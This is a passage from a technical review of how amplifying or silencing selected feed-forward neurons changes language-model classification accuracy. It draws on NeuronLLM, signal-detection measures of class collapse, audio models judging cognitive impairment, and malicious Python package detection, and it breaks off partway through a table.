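This arithmetic leaves out effects through later layers, so the actual margin can only be found by running the altered model. If the facilitating neuron comes first and helps to activate the inhibiting one, silencing the facilitating neuron also weakens the neuron that the researcher is trying to amplify. The network also rescales the running representation before each block, so adding a large vector shrinks the relative weight of everything else. Later components can also compensate for a loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from *The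 Hydra Effect* that such backup replaced about 70% of a missing contribution. With that much compensation for the silenced facilitating neuron, the reverse intervention would give a margin of −0.4 instead of −1.1.

### NeuronLLM

NeuronLLM (Li et al., January 2026) is the most direct test of this two-sided intervention outside code. It used four-option questions from four language tasks: naming an entity's type, dividing a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions.

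They selected neurons from just five examples per task, each with its options in three orders. For each example they kept the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. They discarded any neuron that was in the top group for one example and the bottom group for another, then added up each remaining neuron's scores. They labeled the 100 neurons with the highest totals "good" (facilitating) and the 100 with the lowest "bad" (inhibiting).

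The researchers combined amplifying and silencing in two ways. The "enhancer" doubles the activations of good neurons and silences bad ones, and the "degrader" does the reverse. Each changes 100 neurons in total, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller models. The researchers tested each task on 100 new questions, again in three orders. LLaMA 2-7B could answer only half of these questions, so accuracy could rise or fall.

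The table gives the average change in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. A fall from 56% to 28%, for example, counts as 50%.

| Intervention | LLaMA 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | LLaMA 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading, both groups | 51.4% | 54.2% | 33.0% |
| Degrading, good neurons only | 42.1% | 46.0% | 22.8% |
| Degrading, bad neurons only | 44.6% | 28.9% | 26.0% |
| Degrading, random neurons | opposite effect | opposite effect | 0.4% |
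| Enhancing, both groups | 16.7% | 22.8% | 9.2% |
| Enhancing, good neurons only | 14.3% | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| Enhancing, bad neurons only | 10.8% | 19.3% | 3.7% |
| Enhancing, random neurons | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The degrader lowered LLaMA 2-7B's average accuracy from 54% to about 26%, and Baichuan 2-7B's from 61% to about 27%. Guessing would give 25%. The enhancer instead raised LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy to about 63% and Baichuan 2-7B's to about 75%.

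The gap in effect between selected and random neurons is far too large to be due to chance. However, the random neurons could come from any layer, while the selected ones were mostly in the middle and upper layers, so the comparison is weaker than one using random neurons from the same layers. Intervening on the neurons with the highest activations worked no better than intervening on random ones, and changed accuracy by less than 1% on average.

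The evidence that the two groups work better together is weaker. For the joint interventions, Li and colleagues tried mixes from all bad neurons to all good neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best one for each case. Since the mixes include each group alone, the best mix is very unlikely to do worse than either. In 8 of the 24 combinations of model, task and direction, the joint result is identical to the result for one group alone. In others the gain is substantial. For example, degrading entity recognition in Baichuan 2-7B gave 63.6% with both groups, against 34.0% for the good neurons and 24.4% for the bad. A fairer test would choose the mix on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

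The study also provides no direct evidence about code. Its models date from 2023, and choosing between two labels for a long file is a different problem from choosing among four answers to a short question. However, the study does show that a very small set of neurons, picked using very few examples, can change how often a model is right.

Many of these neurons are not specific to a task. Li and colleagues also changed 100 neurons that their method had selected for more than one task. Accuracy fell by 53.0% in Baichuan 2-7B, almost as much as when they changed the neurons selected for each task separately. It fell by 38.5% in LLaMA 2-7B and by 14.5% in LLaMA 2-13B. Changing neurons that help a model answer multiple-choice questions of any kind would have this effect.

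### Why degrading is easier than enhancing

In all three models, NeuronLLM's degrader changed accuracy by more than twice as much as its enhancer. The difference remains when the operation is the same, so it can't be explained by zero ablation alone, which could break the model by writing in an unnatural value regardless of what the neuron does. In LLaMA 2-7B, doubling bad neurons lowered accuracy by 44.6%, while doubling good ones raised it by 14.3%. Silencing good neurons lowered it by 42.1%, and silencing bad ones raised it by 10.8%.

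Lack of room for improvement does not explain the difference either. LLaMA 2-7B began at 56% accuracy on the commonsense questions, so its score could rise by 79% in relative terms, or fall by 55% before reaching the level of guessing. The enhancer raised it by 8.9%, and the degrader lowered it by 50.3%. Changing more neurons did not help much, as the largest gain with any number up to 500 was 11.2%.

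A likelier reason is that a correct answer depends on many components, and damaging any of the essential ones is enough to lose it. A wrong answer can be fixed only if the model already contains the right information in a form that the chosen neurons can strengthen. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, give an extreme example of such damage. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and silenced units one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Their units included many besides the hidden units of feed-forward layers, and they searched specifically for the most destructive ones.

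The evidence on amplification is weaker. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, scaled up neurons in GPT-2 on 12 tasks and found that the gains were largest where the model gave the correct next token a low probability. Where that probability was under 0.07, it rose by 28% on average. On code completion, where it was 0.32 to 0.51, the average gain was about 3%. They conclude that amplification helps when a model has a relevant but weak signal, but cannot help when the signal is absent. However, these gains are relative, so a small absolute change looks large when the starting probability is low. A 28% increase on a probability of 0.02 adds about half a percentage point.

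Training may also have left most activations near a good level, so that a large change in either direction does harm. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activity predicts false answers. Accuracy on trivia questions was 49.6% with the neurons unchanged, 47.2% with them silenced and 49.0% with them doubled. In a related model on biomedical questions, doubling did more harm than silencing. These effects are small, but they are evidence against the idea that doubling has the opposite effect to silencing.

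Experiments on weights fit the same explanation. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) eliminated a model's ability to solve maths problems by setting selected weights to zero. Scaling up those weights improved scores on school-level problems by only 4–17%, and the best factors were 1.1 for smaller models and 1.01 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They scaled many weights at once, so these factors are not directly comparable to a factor for 100 neurons. Still, the results suggest that a study which tries only a factor of two may miss improvements available at smaller factors.

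Amplifying neurons for one language or task can also reduce accuracy on others. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) strengthened neurons tied to one human language in six models. On three benchmarks, accuracy in that language changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points on average. In other languages it fell by up to 7.2 points. Li and colleagues found that enhancing commonsense reasoning in LLaMA 2-7B reduced accuracy on sentiment by 18.3%.

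The asymmetry is not universal. An earlier method that Li and colleagues tested on LLaMA 2-13B raised accuracy by 6.6% and lowered it by only 4.6%. The asymmetry can also disappear when researchers measure probabilities instead of counting correct answers. For each fact, Dai and colleagues silenced a handful of neurons in BERT or doubled their activations. On average, silencing lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% and doubling raised it by 31%. In the two-neuron example, the margin likewise moves by 1.6 in either direction, but only the downward move affects accuracy because the file already had the right label.

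## Why predictions can collapse toward one class

In the two-neuron example, the reverse intervention lowered one malicious file's margin from +0.5 to −1.1, which changed its label from malicious to benign. If an intervention lowers the margins of all files by a similar amount, the model will label almost everything benign. This is class collapse, which Dao and colleagues observed when they reversed their intervention on malicious packages. A collapsed model's margins may still rank malicious files above benign ones as well as before, even though the model appears unable to recognise malware.

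### Subtracting the same amount from every margin

Suppose the margins of malicious files are normally distributed around a mean of +1 and those of benign files around a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model labels a file "malicious" when its margin is above 0. It mislabels a malicious file only if the margin is more than one standard deviation below the mean for malicious files, which happens 16% of the time, so recall on malicious files is 84%. By symmetry, recall on benign files is also 84%, and so is accuracy.

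Now an intervention subtracts 3 from every margin. The mean margin of the malicious files falls to −2, so only the 2.3% that lie more than two standard deviations above that mean are still classified correctly. The mean margin of the benign files falls to −4, and almost all of them are classified correctly. Accuracy on a balanced test set is about 51%.

A random malicious file's margin exceeds a random benign file's by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The malicious file has the higher margin 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 92%. Subtracting 3 from both margins doesn't change their difference, so the AUROC is still 92% after the collapse. Anyone who can read the margins can restore the original 84% accuracy by moving the threshold from 0 to −3.

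An intervention can instead remove the difference between the classes. If both means move to 0, the margins contain no information about the code, and each class gets a mixture of labels. An intervention can also shift the margins and remove the difference at once. For example, lowering malicious margins by 4 and benign ones by 2 puts both means at −3, so most answers fall into one class and there is no ranking to recover.

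| Intervention | Mean margins (malicious, benign) | Recall on malicious | Recall on benign | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, −1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Common shift | −2, −4 | 2% | >99.9% | 51% | 92% |
| Lost discrimination | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | −3, −3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

The three interventions produce almost the same accuracy, so you can't tell from a fall to chance level which of them happened. For example, NeuronLLM's degrader lowered LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy to about 26% on four-option questions. A model could get that score by always picking the same letter or by picking letters haphazardly.

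Signal detection theory, which began as a way to analyse human perception, has a number for each kind of damage. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use these numbers to study how language models decide whether to act. For malware, they are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of malicious files the model flags, and F is the share of benign files it flags. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes malicious files from benign ones. The criterion, c, measures decision bias, and a positive value means the model is biased against answering "malicious". The unmodified model has d′ = 2 and c = 0. After the common shift, z(H) is −2 and z(F) is −4, so d′ is still 2 but c is 3.

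These formulas need some errors of both kinds, but a collapsed model makes almost none of one kind. In the example, 100 benign files would produce an average of 0.003 false alarms. The researcher would see none, and z(0) is minus infinity. AUROC avoids the problem because it uses the margins instead of the labels.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI after being told that either 20% or 80% of them were. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share it was told, so no change in the criterion was visible. In the 14 comparisons with no such saturation, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ did so in only three. A sentence in a prompt can therefore produce the same kind of shift as a neuron intervention.

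### How selected neurons produce a common shift

In the invented example from the discussion of attribution, neuron A added 0.8 to the margin of every file, while neuron B added 0.5 for malicious files and subtracted 0.5 for benign ones. A reverse intervention on many neurons like A lowers the margins of malicious and benign files alike, so predictions collapse toward one class. A reverse intervention on many neurons like B produces mixed answers, and accuracy eventually falls below 50% as malicious files are classified as benign and benign files as malicious.

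Most neurons are likely to combine the two effects. Suppose the facilitating neurons together contribute +2.0 on malicious files and +1.7 on benign ones, and the inhibiting neurons contribute −1.2 and −1.1. Silencing the facilitating neurons and doubling the inhibiting ones lowers malicious margins by 3.2 and benign margins by 2.8. If the mean margins start at +1 and −1, recall on malicious files falls to 1.4%, while the AUROC falls only from 92% to 87%. These neurons respond differently to malicious and benign files, but the difference is small compared with what they contribute to every file.

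The selection method makes a common shift more likely. If 50 facilitating neurons each add 0.03 to the margin and 50 inhibiting neurons each subtract 0.03, each has little effect alone, but the reverse intervention lowers the margin by 3.0 because every change has the same sign. With 100 random neurons of the same strength, positive and negative changes would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.3. So even if the selected neurons have a much larger effect than random ones, that doesn't show that they distinguish the classes. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that in tasks with two classes, any set of neurons that moves the decision will look specific to the class it favours.

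Choosing components by comparing a model's successes with its failures has a similar problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the running representation. If all the failures come from one class, the difference between successes and failures is largely the difference between the two labels, and the vector may override the model's answer. This problem can arise with a malware classifier that flags too many files, because it fails mostly on benign ones. The paper proposes balancing successes and failures within each class as one remedy.

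The size of the common shift also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a malicious file and 2 on a benign one, and each unit of activation raises the margin by 0.2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the two margins by 0.6 and 0.4, which is a common shift of 0.5 and narrows the gap between them by 0.2. Setting it to 2.5, its average over the two files, lowers the malicious margin by 0.1 and raises the benign one by 0.1, which narrows the gap by the same 0.2 without a common shift.

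*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places such replacements on a scale where +1 is the neuron's value on one input and −1 is its value on a contrasting input. For this neuron, with the malicious file at +1 and the benign one at −1, an activation of zero lies at −5. Silencing the neuron therefore sends later layers a far more "benign" signal than the benign file does, whichever file the model is reading. Zero is neutral only when it lies halfway between the neuron's two values, which the paper reports is rare for units specialised for a task. The neurons with nearly constant activations that Yavuz examined are an extreme case. If a collapse appears under zero ablation but disappears under mean ablation with a balanced reference set, removing the neurons' constant output caused it.

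### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

A common shift can also raise a model's accuracy without making it better at telling the classes apart. Suppose every margin in the original example is 1.5 too high, so that the means are +2.5 and +0.5. The model then correctly classifies 99% of malicious files but only 31% of benign ones, for an accuracy of 65%. Subtracting 1.5 from every margin raises accuracy to 84%. The table shows what happens as the intervention gets stronger.

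| Amount subtracted | Recall on malicious | Recall on benign | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 31% | 65% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 60% | 78% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| 3.0 | 31% | 99% | 65% | 92% |
| 4.5 | 2% | >99.9% | 51% | 92% |

The same intervention corrects a bias at one strength and makes predictions collapse toward one class at three times that strength. In a model with no initial bias, it would reduce accuracy even at low strength. The same change in margin can therefore raise accuracy in one model and lower it in another, depending on each model's initial bias.

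Some models are probably biased toward "malicious" before any neurons are changed. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues found that recall on malicious packages was below 50% in only 1.6% of the configurations they tested, while precision, the share of flagged packages that really were malicious, was below 50% in 51% of them. The precision figure overstates the bias because their test set had 10 malicious files and 93 benign ones. With that mix, 11 false alarms (12% of the benign files) put precision below 50% even if the model catches every malicious file. Still, where false alarms are the main error, silencing neurons that favour "malicious" could raise accuracy without improving the model's understanding of malware.

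Two models with similar accuracy can be biased in opposite directions. In an example from Dong and colleagues, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of recall on the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. Making both models more likely to call the tool would therefore help Gemma and harm Phi.

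They then moved the criterion on purpose by adding a steering vector that made four models readier to act and training each model to imitate its own steered copy. On the five outside benchmarks where they could measure it, AUROC changed by less than 0.02. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, and usually fell by up to four points or barely changed where it had been too ready. In one case it fell by about ten points, because the model already acted nearly every time it should have, so the shift could add little except false alarms.

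When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of steering, adding a constant to the answer word's score (its logit) worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. A neuron intervention meant to improve malware detection should be compared with this simpler baseline. If adding a constant to the logit for "benign" gives the same accuracy, the intervention has only moved the classification threshold.

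Training on correct answers, by contrast, increased sensitivity in all four models and raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points, compared with one to five points for the criterion shift. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over consistently to other benchmarks. As *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, a model that can't tell the classes apart needs better training, and recalibrating its threshold won't help.

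### Collapse in unmodified models

Some models give almost every input the same label even before anyone changes a neuron. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested models on vulnerable Linux kernel code and the repaired versions of that code. The table shows results for pre-2025 vulnerabilities from tests in which the models received no hint about what to look for.

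| Model | Recall on vulnerable code | Recall on repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 96.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% |

All five have an average recall close to 50%. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of vulnerable samples and 95.5% of repaired ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.07. Unlike the invented model with the common shift, it was strongly biased toward flagging code and barely distinguished vulnerable samples from repaired ones. The original Llama flagged about 31% of vulnerable samples and 32% of repaired ones, so its answers were mixed but equally uninformative.

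Further training pushed Llama to opposite extremes, depending on the dataset. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that training shifted the output threshold without teaching the model to reason about security. Amplifying neurons in a model like this could switch its predictions from nearly all "vulnerable" to nearly all "safe" while hardly changing its accuracy.

The label words alone can cause a collapse. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) put labelled examples in the prompts of five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and varied the two words used as class labels. They count a condition as collapsed if at least 80% of the answers are the same label and accuracy is no higher than 60%. With "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" at least 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. With "strong" and "weak", all five models worked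 well. With "safe" and "unsafe", two models answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time, whatever the order or number of examples. Predictions in a malware experiment may therefore collapse more or less strongly with the labels "malicious" and "benign" than with "yes" and "no".

Guo and Yuan also tested whether the collapsed models still had usable margins. In 45 collapsed conditions, they subtracted the average margin over all the test inputs from each input's margin. This restored a balance between the labels in all 45 conditions and restored accuracy in 36, which correspond to the common shift in the first table. In the other nine, which correspond to the case where both kinds of damage occur, the margins contained no information about the input. The same calculation takes no extra model runs after a neuron intervention, but it requires a balanced test set. If 90% of the files were malicious,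 subtracting the average would put the threshold in the wrong place.

### Measurements that separate the cases

Accuracy before and after an intervention isn't enough to show whether the model's decision bias shifted or it became worse at telling the classes apart. The following measurements can distinguish these effects, and most need only the margins that the experiment already produces.

| Measurement | Common shift toward "benign" | Lost discrimination |
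|---|---|---|
| Recall on each class | Falls on malicious code, rises on benign code | Falls on both |
| Share of each label | Almost all "benign" | Mixed |
| AUROC | About the same | Falls toward 50% |
| Mean change in margin | Similar for both classes | Down for malicious code, up for benign code |

The recall figures give a quick test. If correct detections and false alarms rise together, the likely cause is bias. If false alarms rise while correct detections fall, the likely cause is a loss of sensitivity. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses this test for models that apply a user's stored preferences where they don't belong. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that grades building damage from images, counts a change as a pure criterion shift when c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. A tolerance this small needs a large test set, since d′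 can vary by more than that between samples of a few hundred files.

The mean margin can also signal collapse. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, a mean margin above 3 or below −3 identified conditions with heavily one-sided answers at 92.5% precision and 84.7% recall. That cutoff may not suit other models, because collapse depends on the mean relative to the spread. In the example, a mean of −2 for malicious files is enough for collapse because the standard deviation is 1.

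Swapping the labels in the question shows whether a bias concerns the code or the answer word. Suppose a model answers both "Is this code malicious?" and "Is this code safe?", and the margin for each answer is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If e is the evidence that the file is malicious and b is a general preference for "yes", the margins are e + b and −e + b. Margins of 2.0 and 1.0 would mean that e is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so most of the first margin came from the preference for "yes". Dong and colleagues used reversed questions on 16 models that seemed reluctant to act, and in four of them the reluctance was mainly a preference for the word "no". With lettered options, reversing their order reveals a preference for a letter.

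Running the intervention at several strengths shows whether a collapse develops gradually. If the intervention shifts every file's score by the same amount, the files nearest the threshold lose the less favoured label first, while AUROC stays level. A sudden change suggests that the intervention has disrupted the model more generally. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) pushed single neurons increasingly hard in several models until their text abruptly became repetitive. In five Qwen and Llama models, this happened at 1.37 to 1.65 times a strength calculated beforehand from the weights and one run of the model.

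Such a breakdown can go unnoticed in a classification experiment, because one of the two label words always has the higher logit, even if the model would write gibberish. Checking the combined probability of the two labels can reveal it. If that probability falls from 95% to 1%, the margin no longer describes an answer the model would give. Disruption alone can look like class collapse. Dong and colleagues found that when a random steering direction disturbed the answers as much as their chosen direction did, it either left the criterion unchanged or made the model always give the same answer.

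### Cognitive impairment decisions in audio-language models

The most complete measurement of a prediction shift caused by changing neurons comes from a study that did not involve code. Zhao and colleagues tested eight open models that accept speech. Each model received a recording of a person describing a picture of a kitchen scene, a transcript of the recording, or both, and chose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired". The researchers selected neurons only in the five models that performed reliably enough. One of the three excluded models, MOSS-Audio-8B, had labelled every recording in the main test set as impaired before any intervention.

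For each class, the researchers took 15 recordings that the model had classified correctly and with some confidence in both option orders. They looked for neurons whose gate output was positive more often for one class than for the other, and kept the top 0.5% of all feed-forward neurons. Each set had between 2,211 and 23,592 neurons, depending on the model. They silenced each set throughout the prompt and compared the effect with that of silencing 20 random sets matched for size and layer.

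In three of the five models, at least one set of neurons had a significantly larger effect than random sets. The four strongest sets moved the margin by 1.6 to 2.6 on average, while random sets moved it by no more than 0.17. In Kimi-Audio, silencing the "healthy" neurons flipped the classification of 88% of the healthy speakers the model had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random neurons. That gap is too large to dismiss, although the 88% is imprecise because the published rates imply it was 23 of 26 recordings.

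To find out whether the models could still tell the two groups apart, the researchers compared each recording's margin with and without the intervention. If d is the change in one recording's margin, the offset share is

offset share = (mean of d)² / mean of d²

The offset share is the part of the change that a single constant can account for. If three margins change by 1, 2 and 3, the mean change is 2 and the mean of the squared changes is 4.67, so the offset share is 2²/4.67, or 86%. If all three change by 2, it is 100%. The table gives the results for the four strongest sets. The rank correlation compares the order of the recordings before and after silencing, and a value of 1 means the order did not change.

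| Model and input | Neurons silenced | Change in AUROC | Average change in AUROC, random neurons | Rank correlation | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | "Healthy" | −0.059 | +0.002 | 0.925 | 91% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | "Impaired" | −0.040 | −0.003 | 0.953 | 89% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | "Impaired" | +0.001 | +0.003 | 0.964 | 89% |
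| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | "Healthy" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.935 | 61% |

Most of the effect was a shift in decision bias. When the researchers subtracted the mean change from the new margins, 90–97% of the labels matched the unmodified model's. Kimi-Audio misclassified most of the healthy speakers it had previously classified correctly, but it still ranked the speakers in nearly the same order.

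The shift was not perfectly uniform. The first two sets in the table reduced AUROC significantly more than random sets did, although neither reduction was significantly different from zero after correction for multiple tests. Silencing the selected neurons also brought the margins closer together than silencing random ones did. This compression doesn't affect the ranking, but it lets a smaller shift cause a collapse. If an intervention halved all the margins in the first example, subtracting 1.5 would produce the same predictions as subtracting 3 did before. Four weaker sets had offset shares between 36% and 82%, so the common shift did not dominate in every set.

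The four strongest neuron sets all still worked when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced the letters A and B with numbers. Neurons selected using only speech also shifted the models' decisions based only on a transcript, and three of the four strongest sets had significant effects on a separate collection of recordings. Six of seven sets did not change the models' judgments of a speaker's gender. A general preference for one option letter would not produce these results, particularly since the researchers averaged over both option orders.

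The effect also depended on where in the prompt the neurons were silenced. In the two models where the researchers could test this, silencing them only at the final token did little, while silencing them at all earlier tokens had nearly the full effect. With lettered options, silencing had the most effect in the question and options that followed the recording. If malware neurons behave the same way, an experiment that changes them only at the final token could miss most of their influence.

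Silencing more neurons did not always increase the shift. When Zhao and colleagues silenced 1% of Kimi-Audio's neurons instead of 0.5%, the share of correct "healthy" predictions that flipped fell from 88% to 35%. The added neurons largely offset the effect of those ranked above them. A study that tests only one set size could therefore report a collapse or miss one, depending on where it cut off the ranking.

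Finally, to measure how much information about impairment was available inside the models, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the average activations of the selected neurons. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. Classifiers that used random neurons or all the neurons did about as well, so this information was spread across the network, even though silencing a small set of neurons could change most of a model's verdicts. A classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the transcripts reached 0.91, which means that training on labelled recordings accounted for much of the advantage over the models' answers.

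## Malicious-package detection in three models

In a study accepted for the 2026 International Symposium on Empirical Software Engineering and Measurement, Dao and colleagues applied the two-sided intervention to malicious-package detection in three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign Python packages, they searched each model's feed-forward layers for the neurons responsible for its verdicts, then changed those neurons to check whether the verdicts depended on them.

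Amplifying facilitating neurons and suppressing inhibiting ones improved accuracy, and doing the reverse caused it to collapse, but the size and consistency of both effects depended heavily on the model. Dao and colleagues conclude that each model represents malware detection differently within its feed-forward layers.

The abstract supports the claim that changing selected neurons can move malware verdicts in both directions, but it does not show how far the verdicts moved or whether accuracy rose in all three models. It gives no accuracy figures for any model, with or without the intervention. It also omits the attribution formula, the number of neurons changed, the factor by which they were changed, and the class into which the answers collapsed.

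Knowing which class each model collapses into would help show what the facilitating neurons do. If they push toward "malicious" on every file, silencing them should make the model answer "benign". Silencing neurons selected for pushing toward the correct label could cause a collapse into either class, because some may score highly mainly by pushing toward "benign" on benign packages. If the three models collapsed into different classes, the facilitating neurons would probably have different functions in each.

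### The packages

A Python package can include a script, setup.py, that runs on the user's computer during installation. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Zeshan, Ibiyo and colleagues, 2026) shows part of this script from a malicious package called pongreplace. The script starts PowerShell, a Windows command tool, in a hidden window and passes it a long encoded command. The readable code doesn't show what the command does, so a model has to infer malice from the hidden window, the encoding and the lack of an obvious reason for an installer to use either.

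A model can detect a malicious script only if the script is in the prompt. Zeshan and colleagues describe a package with dozens of harmless modules and one malicious setup.py. If the software cuts the text to fit the model's context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), it may remove the only malicious file. The model could then reasonably classify the remaining code as "benign", and a neuron that contributed to that answer would look as if it hindered detection.

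Duplicates are another difficulty. Zeshan and colleagues also print a script from a package called esqpeppywvirtual, which contains the same kind of hidden command and still lists its name as "pongreplace", version 10.4. If a researcher selected neurons using one of these packages and tested them on the other, the test would nearly repeat the selection. *MAL-LLM* (Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people who write PyPI malware don't often reuse code, so such pairs may be uncommon. They are still easy to remove. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection*, did so with exact and approximate file fingerprints, which left 3,049 distinct malicious packages.

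Dao and colleagues drew their data from a registry that collects malicious packages, but a study's results also depend on where its benign packages come from. Gao and colleagues used popular packages matched in size to the malicious ones. Ryan and colleagues, who evaluated 13 models, used the shortest benign packages with at least 20 lines, and none had more than 260 lines. Popular packages are more likely to appear in a model's training data, and a model might recognise them by name. Very short packages may contain little except an installer, which makes them more like typical malware.

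An equal split also differs from PyPI, where Ryan and colleagues estimate that there are about 73 benign packages for each malicious one. If a model correctly classifies 90% of each class, 90% of its alarms will be correct in a balanced test. At 73 to 1, only about 11% will be, because there are many more benign packages to trigger false alarms. A balanced set is sensible for studying neurons, since it keeps the more common class from dominating the scores, but an accuracy gain on it may be of little use to someone screening real uploads.

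### Separate test packages, random neurons and recall

The abstract doesn't say whether Dao and colleagues tested the neurons on packages they had not used to select them. An accuracy gain on new packages would show that the neuron ranking generalises. If they reused the selection packages, part of the gain could come from luck in the selection, and trying several settings on those packages would increase that risk.

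For example, suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of neuron count and factor. Each changes 10% of the model's answers, and each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or cause one. Even though no combination helps, the best would raise measured accuracy by chance, by an average of about 3.4 percentage points on 300 packages or 1.1 points on 3,000. These figures treat the 20 results as independent. In practice the results would overlap, and the gain from chance would be smaller. Chance could not easily explain a gain of ten points, but a gain of two points would need separate test packages to confirm it.

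The abstract doesn't mention silencing and doubling an equal number of random neurons in the same layers as a control. This comparison would show whether the ranking matters. If the random neurons also produced one-sided answers, the collapse would show only that the model is easy to disturb. If they had little effect, the selected neurons would have a special influence on the answer, although that influence might still be a general push toward one label.

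It doesn't report recall for each class either, so the accuracy gain could come from shifting every prediction toward one class. That would correct an initial bias without making the model better at telling the classes apart. Higher recall on both classes would be much stronger evidence that the neurons carry information about malware.

### How well similar models do without intervention

Gao and colleagues provide a useful comparison because two of the four language models they tested are closely related to those of Dao and colleagues. They asked the models to act as security analysts, without giving them worked examples (a zero-shot test). The prompt told the models to assess risky functions, such as those that run other programs, and to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. The precision figures imply equal numbers of malicious and benign packages, so the recall on benign packages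 can be calculated from the published accuracy and the recall on malicious ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall on malicious | Recall on benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 36.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.7% | 65.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 70.1% | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B differ by less than two points in accuracy, but they make different mistakes because Llama flags far more packages, both malicious and benign. Llama flagged 65% of the malicious packages and 78% of the benign ones, while Qwen flagged 36% and 46%.

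Both models flagged benign packages more often than malicious ones. The test used 2,134 malicious packages and about as many benign ones, too many for sampling error to explain the difference. Popular libraries may contain many of the calls that the prompt describes as risky, or the scoring may have counted badly formatted answers as mistakes. Both models scored below the 50% that a program would get by always giving the same answer. Making either model label every package "benign" would raise its accuracy, by 4.6 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama. A modest gain from such a low baseline could therefore be class collapse, where the model gives every package the same label.

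The three models that Dao and colleagues tested may have had much better baselines, which vary a great deal with the packages and the prompt. Without worked examples, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 0.82 on short files in tests by Ryan and colleagues. Ibiyo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B each installation script with reference material from one of three sources: malware-detection rules, security advisories or examples of malicious scripts. The model did only slightly better than guessing, with recall of 55% to 64% on malicious packages and 61% to 78% on benign ones.

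Training improves detection far more. Ibiyo and colleagues replaced the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a two-way classifier and trained the model on short descriptions of what each package's code does. It correctly identified 95% of malicious packages and 99% of benign ones. Zeshan and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a much smaller model, as part of a system that labelled 97.7% of 6,000 installation scripts correctly. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports 99.5% accuracy for PyGuard, a system that extracts behaviour patterns from the mistakes of existing detectors and combines them with a language model. These systems used different test sets, so their scores can't be used to rank them, but the results show that malicious packages contain plenty of evidence that a model misses when it is prompted without training. Unless amplifying neurons produces gains this large, it is mainly useful for studying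 models, and a security team would do better to train a detector.

### Different starting biases and margins

The Gao figures also show how the same intervention could appear to behave differently in two models. The table below gives hypothetical results calculated from the measured recall of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The calculation assumes that each model's margins are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for both classes, then shifts every margin by one standard deviation.

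| Shift in every margin | Packages Qwen2.5-7B flags | Packages Llama 3 8B flags |
|---|---|---|
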